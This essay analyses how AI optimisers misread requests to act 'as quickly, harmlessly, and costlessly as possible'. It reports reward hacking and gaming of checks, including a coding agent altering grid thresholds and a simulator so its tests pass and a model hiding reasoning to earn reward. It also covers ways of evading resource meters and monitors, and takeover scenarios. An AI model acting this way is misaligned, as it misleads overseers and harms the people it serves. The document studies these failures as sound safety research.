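# Asking a powerful AI to act "as quickly, harmlessly, and costlessly as possible": under-specified impact, resource minimisation and low-impact objectives

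## What the request says, and two ways a system can take it

People often tell an AI system how to do a task as well as what to do. An office manager might ask a system with access to the firm's computers to free up space on the file server "as quickly, harmlessly, and costlessly as possible". Requests like this raise a general problem in AI safety, which is that a capable system can satisfy the wording of a request by means that the person making it would never have accepted. The cautious words at the end may do little to prevent that.

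The request sounds safe because each adverb would restrain a human helper, but most of that restraint comes from what the helper already knows. A technician told to clear a full disk "harmlessly" asks colleagues before deleting their folders. If also told to do it "quickly", the technician does it this afternoon rather than next week, but doesn't skip the backup. The technician knows that a file nobody has opened for a year may be the only copy of a contract, and that the manager would rather have a full disk than an empty one.

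A listener of this kind treats the request as evidence of what the manager wants and fills in the rest from background knowledge. A system can also treat the request as the definition of a quantity to improve. Suppose a programmer translates it into gigabytes freed, minutes elapsed, money spent and complaints received. One command that wipes the whole server does very well on all four measures. It takes seconds, costs nothing and, if the complaints mailbox is on the same server, stops any complaints from arriving.

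An *objective* is the quantity a system uses to rank outcomes or plans. An *optimiser* is a system that searches for the plan that scores best on its objective, and a *maximiser* always chooses the top-scoring plan. The complaint count is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the manager wants. A *side effect* is a change that a system causes in carrying out a task but that is not part of the task, such as the loss of the contracts.

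Plans rarely have certain results, so an optimiser usually compares them by *expected utility*, the average score of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the objective counts only gigabytes freed. Deleting duplicate files frees 400 gigabytes for certain, so it scores 400. Deleting whole folders frees 1,000 gigabytes with probability 0.9 and otherwise frees none, so it scores 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900. A maximiser therefore deletes the folders. Even if the folders hold the only copies of the contracts, the scores stay the same, because the objective gives no weight to anything it omits, however much the manager cares about it.

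*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gave the same warning before this vocabulary existed. In one example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points while sacrificing national survival, if the rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Wiener wrote that when people cannot step in because a machine acts too fast and irrevocably, they had better be sure of having given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His condition about speed applies to the manager's request, because "quickly" shortens the time in which anyone could notice a mistake.

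### The Outcome Pump

The best-known version of the problem comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of very capable AI. Its example is an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and doesn't accept instructions in English. The device contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so the user only ever lives through a future in which it does.

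The user can also grade outcomes by giving each its own probability of a reset. Suppose a fair coin has a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Heads then avoids a reset 1% of the time and tails 99% of the time, so the odds go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. In general, the chance of ending up with an outcome is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by its probability of avoiding a reset. The table of reset probabilities, which Yudkowsky calls the future function, serves as an objective.

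A fire traps the user's elderly mother in a building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The pump has scanners and can match patterns, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the pump pick out the whole body connected to them, and makes a reset less likely the further that body gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes, blowing the building apart and throwing the mother's body into the air. This outcome scores very highly under the future function because her distance from the centre rises very fast.

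The pump has a safety feature called the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it, so the device should avoid outcomes that would upset the user that much. But as the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls from the sky and kills them. The button press was a proxy for regret, and a dead user can't press it. This detail may matter more for the manager's request than the explosion does. An optimiser is likely to receive "harmlessly" as a similar proxy, such as an alarm or a complaint, and some plans stop the signal without preventing the harm.

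The obvious repair is to forbid explosions, so the user assigns a near-certain reset to futures in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume. This time the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck, which leaves her outside and the building in one piece. Under the rule about probabilities, such an ending may come up because people do fall from windows in fires, so the future function has to change the odds only a little.

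One could keep adding clauses. The short-lived Open-Source Wish Project tried to do this for common wishes, aiming for wording that even an uncooperative genie could not twist. Version 1.1 of its wish for immortality specifies how much faster than average the body must heal, and limits disabling illness to ten days in a row or fifteen in a year. Yudkowsky imagines the project's wish for the burning building. It would require that the mother be moved outside the building's boundaries, but not by exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that no boundaries remain, or waiting until the fire is out and a rescue worker carries away the body.

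Yudkowsky considers the project futile, except as an illustration of how not to approach the problem. Each clause records the user's judgement of one possible future, and there are far too many futures to list. The user also ranks futures instead of only sorting them into good and bad. It is better for the mother to escape with terrible burns than to die, and better still for her to escape unhurt. Losing the family dog in the rescue would be acceptable but better avoided. The user would also have to decide whether the rescue could justify the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description could capture all these judgements, but it need not be small, and nobody can tell in advance which judgements a given plan will depend on. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

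That strong claim depends on how powerful the device is. A pump that could only choose between two staircases would need a much shorter wish. The essay distinguishes genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from those for which no wish is safe, so the conclusion applies fully only where the range of possible plans is very wide.

### Why each patch leads to a similar plan

People tend not to foresee these outcomes because they never consider plans they would rank as terrible. Yudkowsky compares them to some early biologists, who considered only solutions they would have used themselves and so expected selection for small subpopulations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, especially of immature females.

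Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), describes the general mechanism. If people dislike X, the plan that scores highest on an objective U, they can subtract a penalty P from the score of every plan they recognise as an instance of X. The new objective, U − P, still rewards the features that made X score highest, so the new best plan is often one that differs from X just enough to avoid the penalty.

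The page illustrates this with a long hypothetical. Programmers give a system the goal of human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As its abilities grow, it finds the option of giving people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, and cocaine then scores highest. They penalise the drugs on the schedule of prohibited drugs one by one, and the system starts planning research into a drug that is not listed. Later patches lead to a separate machine that administers heroin, then to paying humans to administer it, then to an advertising campaign. After the last patch, the system goes back to helping with the garbage and all seems well, until it is capable enough to resist editing and finds a way to make human brains flood themselves with their own opiates. Good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch is complete, because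 the system may not have found the next option yet.

Arbital lists conditions under which to expect this. The system must choose plans by their consequences, or run some similar search, so that whatever led it to X can also lead it to similar plans. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to check all of those plans. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square holds because one can inspect the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works like the centre. Finally, the designers must lack a complete criterion of success. Chess programmers have one in the definition of checkmate, so they do not need to keep patching their description of winning.

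*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether a system could learn the general rule from the patches. It imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, but would like it to infer that it should leave all vases alone. A harder step would be to infer from bans on vacuuming the cat or using bleach on paintings that it must not imprison small children. A commenter beneath the post argues that current learning methods favour simple rules, which helps here because "break no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. The same preference does harm when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If humans reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the evidence more simply than any rule about what the humans value. The post's author later wrote that he no longer really agreed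 with it, but did not say which part he had rejected.

"Harmlessly" stands in for a very long list of conditions. Arbital's example of "poisonous" is a good comparison, since the word is short in English but enormously complicated as a description of which molecules hurt a human body. If a designer could put every relevant human value into a system, the instruction "do this, but not in a bad way" would be enough. Without those values, someone still has to specify what "harmlessly" means.

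A commenter on the Arbital page accepts the mechanism but doubts that it will matter much. The commenter thinks maximising a formula minus an ad hoc penalty is so plainly doomed that reasonable people will build something else. The reply is that advanced systems will probably end up maximising over some rich space of options, whatever their builders call the design. Much of the disagreement about the manager's request is about whether that reply is right.

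### Understanding the request and acting on it

The Outcome Pump cannot understand a sentence. Language models can, and some readers have cited the essay as a failed prediction that machines would not. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note rejecting this reading. He points out that the example contains no AI and that the argument concerns the complexity of human values. That complexity matters for what designers must get a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) to want, but it does not limit what such a system could predict or understand. A system "wants" something, in this sense, if that thing counts in its choice of plans, whether or not the system has feelings. It could predict that an explosion will horrify the user and still give that prediction no weight when choosing a plan.

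Critics have long doubted that a supposedly brilliant machine would do this. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacks the scenario in which an AI with the goal of human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The scenario assumes that a system too intelligent for anyone to stop would still believe that benevolence might involve forcing people into something violently against their will. Loosemore argues that any competent system would know its reasoning can go wrong and would treat its programmers' protests as evidence that it had. He adds that programmers could include code that checks plans against their stated intentions. Yudkowsky had warned that a system built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to get their approval. Loosemore asks why a system that must check before acting would rewire them before asking.

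That is a fair criticism of a loosely described scenario. It is a weaker objection to the distinction between understanding and wanting, because a system that maximises a happiness formula need not believe anything false about benevolence. It can be right about both what people meant and which plan scores highest, but it chooses plans only by their score. Loosemore's argument about design is stronger. The scenarios assume that one explicit function governs everything the system does, and he observes that nobody had built a general intelligence of that type. The general intelligences that did exist were about seven billion humans, whose behaviour he attributes to many weak constraints acting together. In a system like that, knowing what the manager meant could directly influence the choice of plan.

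Language models turned this into a question about existing systems. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts that MIRI's researchers never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. He says they expected it to be hard to write down a function that reflects human values, and separately hard to get a system to care about it. He thinks GPT-4 made the first problem look easier than they had portrayed it, because people could ask it which outcomes were good and get answers nearly as reliable as an average person's. It also generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said. Barnett also quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceding that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such command of language so early. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he allows that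 the model might only predict human morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its training generalised well. He adds that smarter systems will not automatically be as easy to align.

Both sides can be right about different systems, depending largely on whether developers set a system's goals before or after it learns what people mean. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* considers a machine that might improve suddenly and unpredictably. Its makers would have to set its goals before it learned anything, so they could not use its later understanding to state them, and the Outcome Pump would be a reasonable model of their position. Deep networks, the technology behind language models, do not seem to improve this way at sub-human levels of training, so developers can let a network learn what people mean and then train it to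 act on that knowledge.

A system successfully trained in this way should mostly interpret the manager's words as the technician would, though experiments are needed to show how well agents keep doing so when told to save time and money. The other interpretation returns whenever someone turns the request into a score and has a system search hard for ways to raise it. Rewarding the same model for gigabytes freed per minute gives it an incentive to wipe the server, even if it understands the word "harmlessly" very well.

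## Three things to minimise at once, and what "quickly" rewards

A programmer who turns such a request into a score has to decide how to trade off speed, harm and cost, because the quickest, least harmful and cheapest plans are usually different. Paying a contractor overtime saves hours but costs money, and testing a repair before it goes live avoids some harm but takes longer. "As possible" has no single answer until someone either sets relative weights for time, harm and money or ranks them by priority.

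We can rule out some plans without setting exchange rates between the measures. One plan *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If two repairs cost the same and do the same harm, but one finishes an hour sooner, the faster one dominates. The plans that no other plan dominates make up the *Pareto frontier*. Moving from one point on the frontier to another always makes at least one measure worse, so choosing between them requires judging which measures matter more.

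### A website repair

Suppose a small online shop asks a system to fix its broken website "as quickly, harmlessly, and costlessly as possible". Plan A is a careful repair that takes 6 hours and costs $300. Plan B wipes the site and restores an old backup, which takes 20 minutes and costs $20 but loses a day of orders. The programmer gives each plan 10 points per hour, 1 point per dollar and 1,000 points per unit of harm, and the system picks the plan with the lowest total.

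If the programmer forgot to list lost orders as a harm, A scores 6 × 10 + 300 = 360 and B scores 1/3 × 10 + 20, or about 23. Changing the weights can't fix this. B is faster and cheaper than A, and both show zero harm, so B gets the lower total under any positive weights. Raising the harm weight changes neither total, because it is multiplied by zero in both.

If the lost orders count as one unit of harm, B scores about 1,023 and A wins. B no longer dominates A, so the weights now matter. B would win again if the harm weight were below about 337, or if the shop gave time a high enough weight. At 200 points per hour, A scores 1,500 and B about 1,087, including the lost orders. That could be right for a shop that loses more sales by staying offline than by restoring the backup, but the score can reflect this only if someone knows both figures.

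Ranking the three goals in strict priority avoids the exchange rates, but the first goal then always overrides the others. If avoiding harm comes first, no saving of time or money can justify even the slightest additional risk. A system following that ranking would test for another day to cut the chance of losing one order from one in a million to one in two million, and then look for more tests to run. If time comes first, the system picks B no matter what the backup destroys.

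Plan C copies the day's orders to another machine before restoring the backup. It takes an hour, costs $60 and loses nothing.

| Plan | Time | Cost | Orders lost | Score, loss left out | Score, loss counted as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful repair | 6 hours | $300 | none | 360 | 360 |
| B: wipe and restore | 20 minutes | $20 | one day | 23 | 1,023 |
| C: copy orders, then restore | 1 hour | $60 | none | 70 | 70 |

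C dominates A, so "quickly" and "costlessly" are useful here because they move the system from one safe plan to another that uses fewer resources. But if the loss is left out, B also dominates C.

Even a complete list of harms doesn't guarantee a good choice. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models people as valuing several attributes of the world and preferring more of each. The agent's objective also rises with each attribute, but may trade them off at different rates. If people value a state at 2a + b and the agent values it at a + 2b, the agent may give up a good deal of a to get more b. The paper proves that when the attainable combinations are bounded, any point on the Pareto frontier is the top choice under some objective of this kind, including the frontier point people like least.

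Their example is a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. With a limited budget for ingredients, it can serve more meals by buying worse food. Under at least one objective that rewards both attributes, the best plan is to serve as many meals as the budget allows and let satisfaction fall to its minimum.

This result concerns which objectives exist, and Cross and colleagues don't estimate how often training would produce such an objective. They also point out that the agent at least ends up on the frontier. Leaving an attribute out is a more serious mistake than setting a poor exchange rate. Cross and colleagues build on work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found conditions under which an objective that omits one attribute always leads to catastrophe. The website is a small example of the difference,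 since a poor exchange rate may select B, but omitting the lost orders selects B at every exchange rate.

### What minimising time rewards

Plan B is quick largely because it skips the diagnosis. A technician repairing the site has to find out which file broke it and what else depends on that file, but can wipe the site without knowing either. Deleting files is usually faster than sorting them, and shutting down another program that is using a file is faster than waiting for it to finish. Forceful plans therefore tend to start with an advantage when a system minimises time.

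Checks also take time, and most of them find nothing. Suppose the system could spend 40 minutes on a test that lowers the chance of losing the orders from 5% to 1%. At 10 points per hour, the test loses about 7 points but avoids 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 points of expected harm, so the system will run it if the score includes lost orders. If the score omits them, the test still loses 7 points and gains nothing. Asking the owner scores even worse, because the owner may not reply until morning. If the clock stops once the home page loads, the score also omits the hours that staff spend reconstructing orders the next day.

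Minimising time can also reward a system for gathering resources before it starts. Suppose the repair needs 100 hours of computing, which the system can divide evenly among several machines, and it takes 6 minutes to get control of each machine. With n machines the total time in hours is

0.1n + 100/n.

The total time is lowest with 32 machines, at about 6.3 hours. A more capable system that needs only 36 seconds to gather each machine does best with 100 and finishes in 2 hours. If the clock starts only when the repair begins, gathering machines adds nothing to the measured time, so one more always helps. The time score is the same whether the machines are rented or belong to someone who never agreed to lend them. "Costlessly" might discourage taking machines without permission, depending on whose costs it covers.

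If the shop instead asks for the repair within 24 hours, five machines are enough, and the system gets no extra reward for finishing in 2 hours rather than 20. When the system becomes better at acquiring machines, the number that minimises time rises from 32 to 100, but five are still enough to meet the deadline.

A deadline has to be long enough for a careful plan, since a 30-minute limit would leave only B. A system that maximises the *probability* of meeting the deadline could still have reason to acquire spare machines in case some fail. But the owner can choose a generous limit, whereas an instruction to be as quick as possible rewards the system for every minute it saves.

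### How much information a safe objective needs

The owner could read three plans and reject B, but a very capable system has far more plans than anyone can read. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell such a system for its objective to be safe.

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true preferences give every outcome a reward between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward for the agent before the agent learns how the environment works. After learning this, the agent chooses the policy (a complete plan of action) with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, which here means they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

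The paper gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulator tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The proxy reward is high even as the risk of a serious blackout rises. As with the patched wishes, there are too many such tricks to forbid in advance.

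The paper defines catastrophe by comparing the agent with two uninformed alternatives. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy that uses no information about either the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, an untrained humanoid robot might fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that has nothing to do with what people want. The paper predicts that this value would be much lower, because such an agent might rearrange the world into something people would hardly recognise. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two values.

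Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if performance is to stay at or above the threshold:

I ≥ D / p.

I is the *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy, measured in bits. If everything the agent knows about the true reward comes from a fixed-length message sent by the designer, that message must be at least I bits long. An outcome's attainability is the best chance that an agent who knows the environment has of bringing it about, averaged over the environments that might be real. The number p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

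D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold with a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the primordial value plus half the corresponding standard deviation of the true reward. D is large when mindless optimisation does far worse than the threshold.

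A simplified case in the paper explains the division by p. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe and carries one of L labels. Only outcomes with one of those labels will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which label that will be. The proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome at the top of each of the L groups. The designer has to supply separate information about what is safe in each group, so the total grows with L. Any given outcome has a 1/L chance of carrying the right label, so p is 1/L.

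With the threshold at 0.5 and the second coin's chance of heads at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. If that chance is one half, 8 bits satisfy the bound.

Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. In the coding example, an outcome is a full history of future prompts, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. This estimate seems hasty, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits, even if describing it in full takes terabytes. Identifying a safe outcome would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

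### Conditions and limits of the theorem

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. But human preferences about different outcomes are related. Someone who hears that the shop minds losing Monday's orders can guess that it would mind losing Tuesday's.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p now refers to the most attainable cell. The paper argues that this may not help much, because similar outcomes may tend to be attainable or unattainable together, in which case p stays as small as before. That depends on how broad the cells are. If one cell covered every future in which the agent leaves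 things roughly as they are, a capable agent could probably reach it in almost any environment, and p would be close to 1. The bound would then shrink to D, which might be a few bits. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a designer could use little information to describe a small change to the world.

The theorem also requires the true reward to be independent of which distributions over outcomes the agent can bring about. This assumption is questionable because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves, and evolution has adapted them to it. A later paper by the same authors makes a similar point, noting that people both want oxygen and live on a planet that has it.

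The result covers objectives that the designer fixes in advance and the agent maximises. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by continuing to learn what the designer wants, from feedback on its behaviour and by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They also note that companies often train a system for a limited period and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise an outcome-based objective once deployed, but they leave open whether it might behave as if it did.

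A third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents under weaker optimisation pressure. The agent earns proxy reward but pays a penalty for departing from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some positive level of pressure let the agent do better than the contemporary value, provided that some of those uninformed policies might turn out better than others. The proxy in the proof is a faint copy of the true reward mixed with random noise. This is encouraging for short instructions, but a programmer's version of "harmlessly" may not resemble that proxy. Its errors may all be in the same direction, as they are when it omits lost orders.

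The definition of catastrophe has also changed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that an early version of the first paper based its definition on what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now consider this problematic, because whether that result is catastrophic depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious.

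They replace it with two other reference values. The *baseline value* is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a course of events that is independent of the designer's preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for some η between 0 and 1, if

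V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

Performance is 0-catastrophic if it is no better than having no agent, and 1-catastrophic if it loses all the value that separates the baseline from an arbitrary world. The paper calculates both values for a small grid in which people have already moved to a good position and keep moving towards a better one. The baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any performance at or below 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

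Suppose people have spent years building a city in the video game Minecraft, and the orthogonal course of events fills the map with randomly chosen blocks at each moment. A very short program can describe this course of events, which leaves no city. The outcome is still far better than what a malicious agent could do, such as building a city of giant spiders for a designer who is terrified of them. A robot that knocks over a vase also does worse than the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the gap between the baseline and the orthogonal value.

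The new definition seems better because it separates accidents from disasters without requiring us to predict how a superintelligence would behave. Plan B is also clearly an accident under this definition, because losing a day of orders would hurt the shop without undoing most of what people value. But the later paper proves no new information bound, so anyone applying the original theorem to the new definition still has to show that a similar bound holds.

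### What three adverbs add

"As quickly, harmlessly, and costlessly as possible" is 50 characters long, or 400 bits at eight bits per character. That is one ten-millionth of the 4 billion bits required in the illustration above. If a programmer wrote a simple formula for each adverb and had a powerful system maximise the total, the formulas might add a few thousand bits. Such an objective could not be safe under the theorem's conditions if outcomes are as hard to attain as the paper assumes.

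A language model receives the same 50 characters after training on a vast amount of human writing, and often on people's explicit judgements of its answers. The message in the theorem therefore includes whatever that training conveys about human preferences, as well as the bits in the sentence itself. The adverbs then act more like a reference to something the system has already learned, as they do for the technician with the full disk. The system may still have too little information, since the bound is a minimum and much of the training text has little to do with anyone's preferences. The learned preferences also help only if they govern what the system does.

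### Whether imperfect constraints could be enough

Some critics think the search for a perfectly safe objective sets the wrong standard. The case against patching wishes assumes that disaster stays likely however many conditions the designer adds. If each condition makes a disastrous plan harder to carry out, adding conditions looks more like debugging a program.

On this view, a system needs more ability to take over the world within constraints than without them. Early systems are more likely to fall below that higher level, since less capable systems are easier to build. The constraints only have to make takeover less attractive than doing the task, even if it remains possible. A system that must repair the website by tomorrow evening for under $500, without deleting any order, has little to gain from seizing power and very little time to do it.

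This version drops "as possible" and sets limits on time and cost instead of asking the AI to minimise them, so the argument supports rewriting the request more than it supports the original wording. "As quickly as possible" hardly works as a constraint, because it penalises slow plans, which are often the careful ones.

Another weakness of the argument is that constraints can share a flaw, especially if the same people wrote them all. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts would let through one attempt in a thousand if they failed independently, but one in ten if they always failed together. Tight limits can also make a system useless for work that requires long-term planning. Defenders reply that developers could divide much of that work into smaller jobs, and that a limit much looser than ordinary work requires can still remove most of what a system would gain by taking over.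 That seems right for repairing a website but less clear for tasks that nobody yet knows how to divide.

More seriously, an argument based on making bad plans harder than the task gives little protection against ordinary harm. Taking over the world is much harder than repairing a website, so even rough constraints could keep a system working on the repair. But wiping the website is easier than repairing it, and that is the kind of harm the shop owner is most likely to suffer. The argument's defenders accept that preventing extinction is an easier problem than making a system safe in the everyday sense.

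Imperfect constraints can still help with everyday harm. Suppose a monitor detects each lost order with probability q, and the system incurs the 1,000-point penalty only when a loss is detected. Plan B then has an expected score of about 23 + 1,000q, which is worse than Plan A's once q exceeds about 34%. The monitor can be less accurate if there is a better safe alternative. If the system can also choose Plan C, which scores 70, detecting 5% of losses is enough to make Plan B the worse choice.

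This calculation treats q as fixed, but a system that searches widely can look for a version of Plan B that the monitor tends to miss. A version with a 2% chance of detection would score about 43 and beat both A and C. Arbital's account of patched objectives describes the same problem. The agent in the information theorem is an extreme case because it knows its environment completely and would always find the best such version. A real system has to work to search, so for the website, an imperfect constraint works as long as finding a gap in the monitor is harder than thinking of copying the orders first.

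## What "costlessly" leaves open: whose resources count, and the difference between a budget and a minimum

The scores for the website repair counted only the dollars the shop would spend. A repair also uses electricity, computing time and somebody's attention, much of which may come from people other than the owner. If the system runs its tests on a customer's computer without asking, the shop's bill falls while the customer pays for the power. An objective based on the shop's bill counts this as a saving, because moving a cost to someone else lowers the bill as much as avoiding it.

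To turn "costlessly" into a number, a programmer has to decide which resources to count, whose resources to count, where to measure them, and whether earnings offset spending. If cost means money spent minus money earned, a system that spends $60 on the repair and sells the customer list for $5,000 has a cost of −$4,940, and it could lower that further by selling more things. If the programmer counts only spending, the cost cannot fall below zero.

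Costs that fall on different people may also need different prices. *RideWay* (2026) is a benchmark for language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools with which they can act. An extra message to the user often makes a person wait or repeat something, while an extra tool call may confirm that what the user wants is available. The benchmark therefore gives a successful run the cost

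C = a × (excess tool calls) + b × (excess user turns)

and the score e^(−C). Its designers estimated a and b from people's preferences between pairs of successful runs at the same task. If a were 0.05 and b were 0.2, for example, two extra tool calls and one extra turn would reduce a perfect score to e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. Comparing only successful runs keeps a cheap failure from beating an expensive success. The formula still covers just two kinds of burden, so it would miss the customer's electricity.

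### The street lamp

To test whether penalising resource use would keep a powerful system's plans small, imagine an AI that has to keep the light on a street corner at a constant level. The sun changes that level every day, so people worried about narrow goals have suggested that the system might treat the sun as an obstacle. An engineer might respond that nobody would ask for a constant level, and that asking for a broad, serviceable range might produce a lamp that also shades the street, but would hardly lead the system to try to destroy the sun. Critics reply that people could still remove the lamp or the road, or use up energy that the lamp will need later. A system whose only goal was the light might therefore get rid of the people, then secure the rest of the universe for spare parts.

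Defenders of the lamp have proposed a more careful objective:

F(light at the detectors) − G(resources used).

F is flat across the acceptable band and falls smoothly on either side. It uses several detectors in case one fails or is covered, and it counts only the next five years, after which the owners expect to review the system. G rises faster and faster as the lamp uses more resources, and could shoot up beyond any reasonable amount.

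A lamp with this objective would still have some reason to resist removal or guard against asteroids. But thinking about threats also uses resources, so it would stop considering a threat once it expected no countermeasure to be worth the resources. It might even reject a plan that was certain to work if the plan used too many. Similarly, someone who wants a tasty meal every day could make that more certain by becoming a dictator, but there are much easier ways to get one. The comparison is less reassuring for a system that finds taking over the world easy, or that badly underestimates the difficulty.

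Suppose five years of light are worth 100 points. An ordinary lamp provides them with probability 0.95 and uses resources worth 10 points, so it scores 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85. No plan can earn more than 100 points for light, so any plan that uses resources worth more than 15 points in total scores below the ordinary lamp. This rules out asteroid defences and world government without anyone having to list them.

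However, the system might avoid the meter. It could make itself more intelligent, earn money on the stock market and buy generators, so that its own thinking no longer appears on the electricity bill. It could then take control of anything that might threaten the generators. If the meter is inside the system, it could build a copy of itself without one. Suppose such a plan keeps the light on with probability 0.999 and uses 2 points' worth of metered resources and another 10,000 points' worth off the meter. It scores 99.9 − 2 = 97.9, which is more than the ordinary lamp scores, but it would score −9,902.1 if the unmetered resources were counted.

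The defenders reply that G should count all resources directed at the goal, wherever they come from. Stock market profits then count when the system spends them, and so does everything the copy uses, even if the copy ignores costs and hides its work from the original. They admit that "directed at the goal" is hard to define for a machine, but argue that a system able to plan all this must already understand causes well enough to trace the resources. That may be true, but as with the meaning of a request, the system's understanding helps only if the designers can make G depend on it.

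An imperfect meter can still limit the true cost. If it measures a fraction m of a plan's true cost, a plan that beats the ordinary lamp can cost at most 15/m. A meter that measures a tenth of all costs limits the true cost to 150. In the generator plan, the meter measures only 2 points in 10,002, or 0.02%, and the plan would have lost if the meter had measured slightly more than 0.15%. But m differs between plans, and a wide search tends to find plans whose costs the meter misses, as with the monitor for lost orders.

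### Moving a cost instead of saving it

Language models have learned a small-scale version of this during *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and every *token* (a word or part of a word) takes computing power to produce. Some developers tried to save computing power by giving a higher reward for correct answers without the reasoning. Their software identified these "non-thinking" answers by a marker at the beginning.

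In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a model called AutoThink after its first stage of this kind of training. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the responses that the software classed as thinking averaged 11,976 tokens, and those it classed as non-thinking averaged 10,845. The model had moved its reasoning into the part labelled as the answer, so it earned the higher reward while saving less than 10% of the tokens. It need not have intended to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward.

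Gan and colleagues set a separate length limit for each question. During training, they sampled several responses and limited non-thinking answers to twice the average length of the final solutions that followed openly labelled reasoning. A correct non-thinking answer within the limit earned 2 points, and a correct answer with open reasoning earned 1. A non-thinking answer over the limit lost 2 points even if it was correct. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the trained models used about half as many tokens as the original models and were more accurate. Fewer than 10% of the answers classed as non-thinking still contained hidden reasoning. A single limit for all questions had worked less well, because a plain answer to a hard question can be longer than the reasoning for an easy one.

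A measure can also track the use of one resource correctly while the use of another rises. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Moonshot AI, describes training a main agent to divide work among *sub-agents*, systems that it starts and instructs to act for it. The developers measure time in *critical steps*, which in each stage are the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the main agent uses one step to start 20 sub-agents and each takes 50 steps, the run has 51 critical steps but 1,001 steps in total. Adding 20 more sub-agents that each take 50 useless steps would raise the total to 2,001 but leave the critical steps at 51.

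This measure makes sense for someone waiting for an answer, but it gives no reason to avoid wasteful parallel work. The developers recognised a related problem with their reward for starting sub-agents. They had added it because the main agent otherwise tended to do everything alone, but it could encourage the agent to start many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. They therefore added a reward for completed subtasks and gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that removing these rewards stops the agent from collecting them by starting too many sub-agents. It also notes that Moonshot has not published enough about its data and methods for others to reproduce the result.

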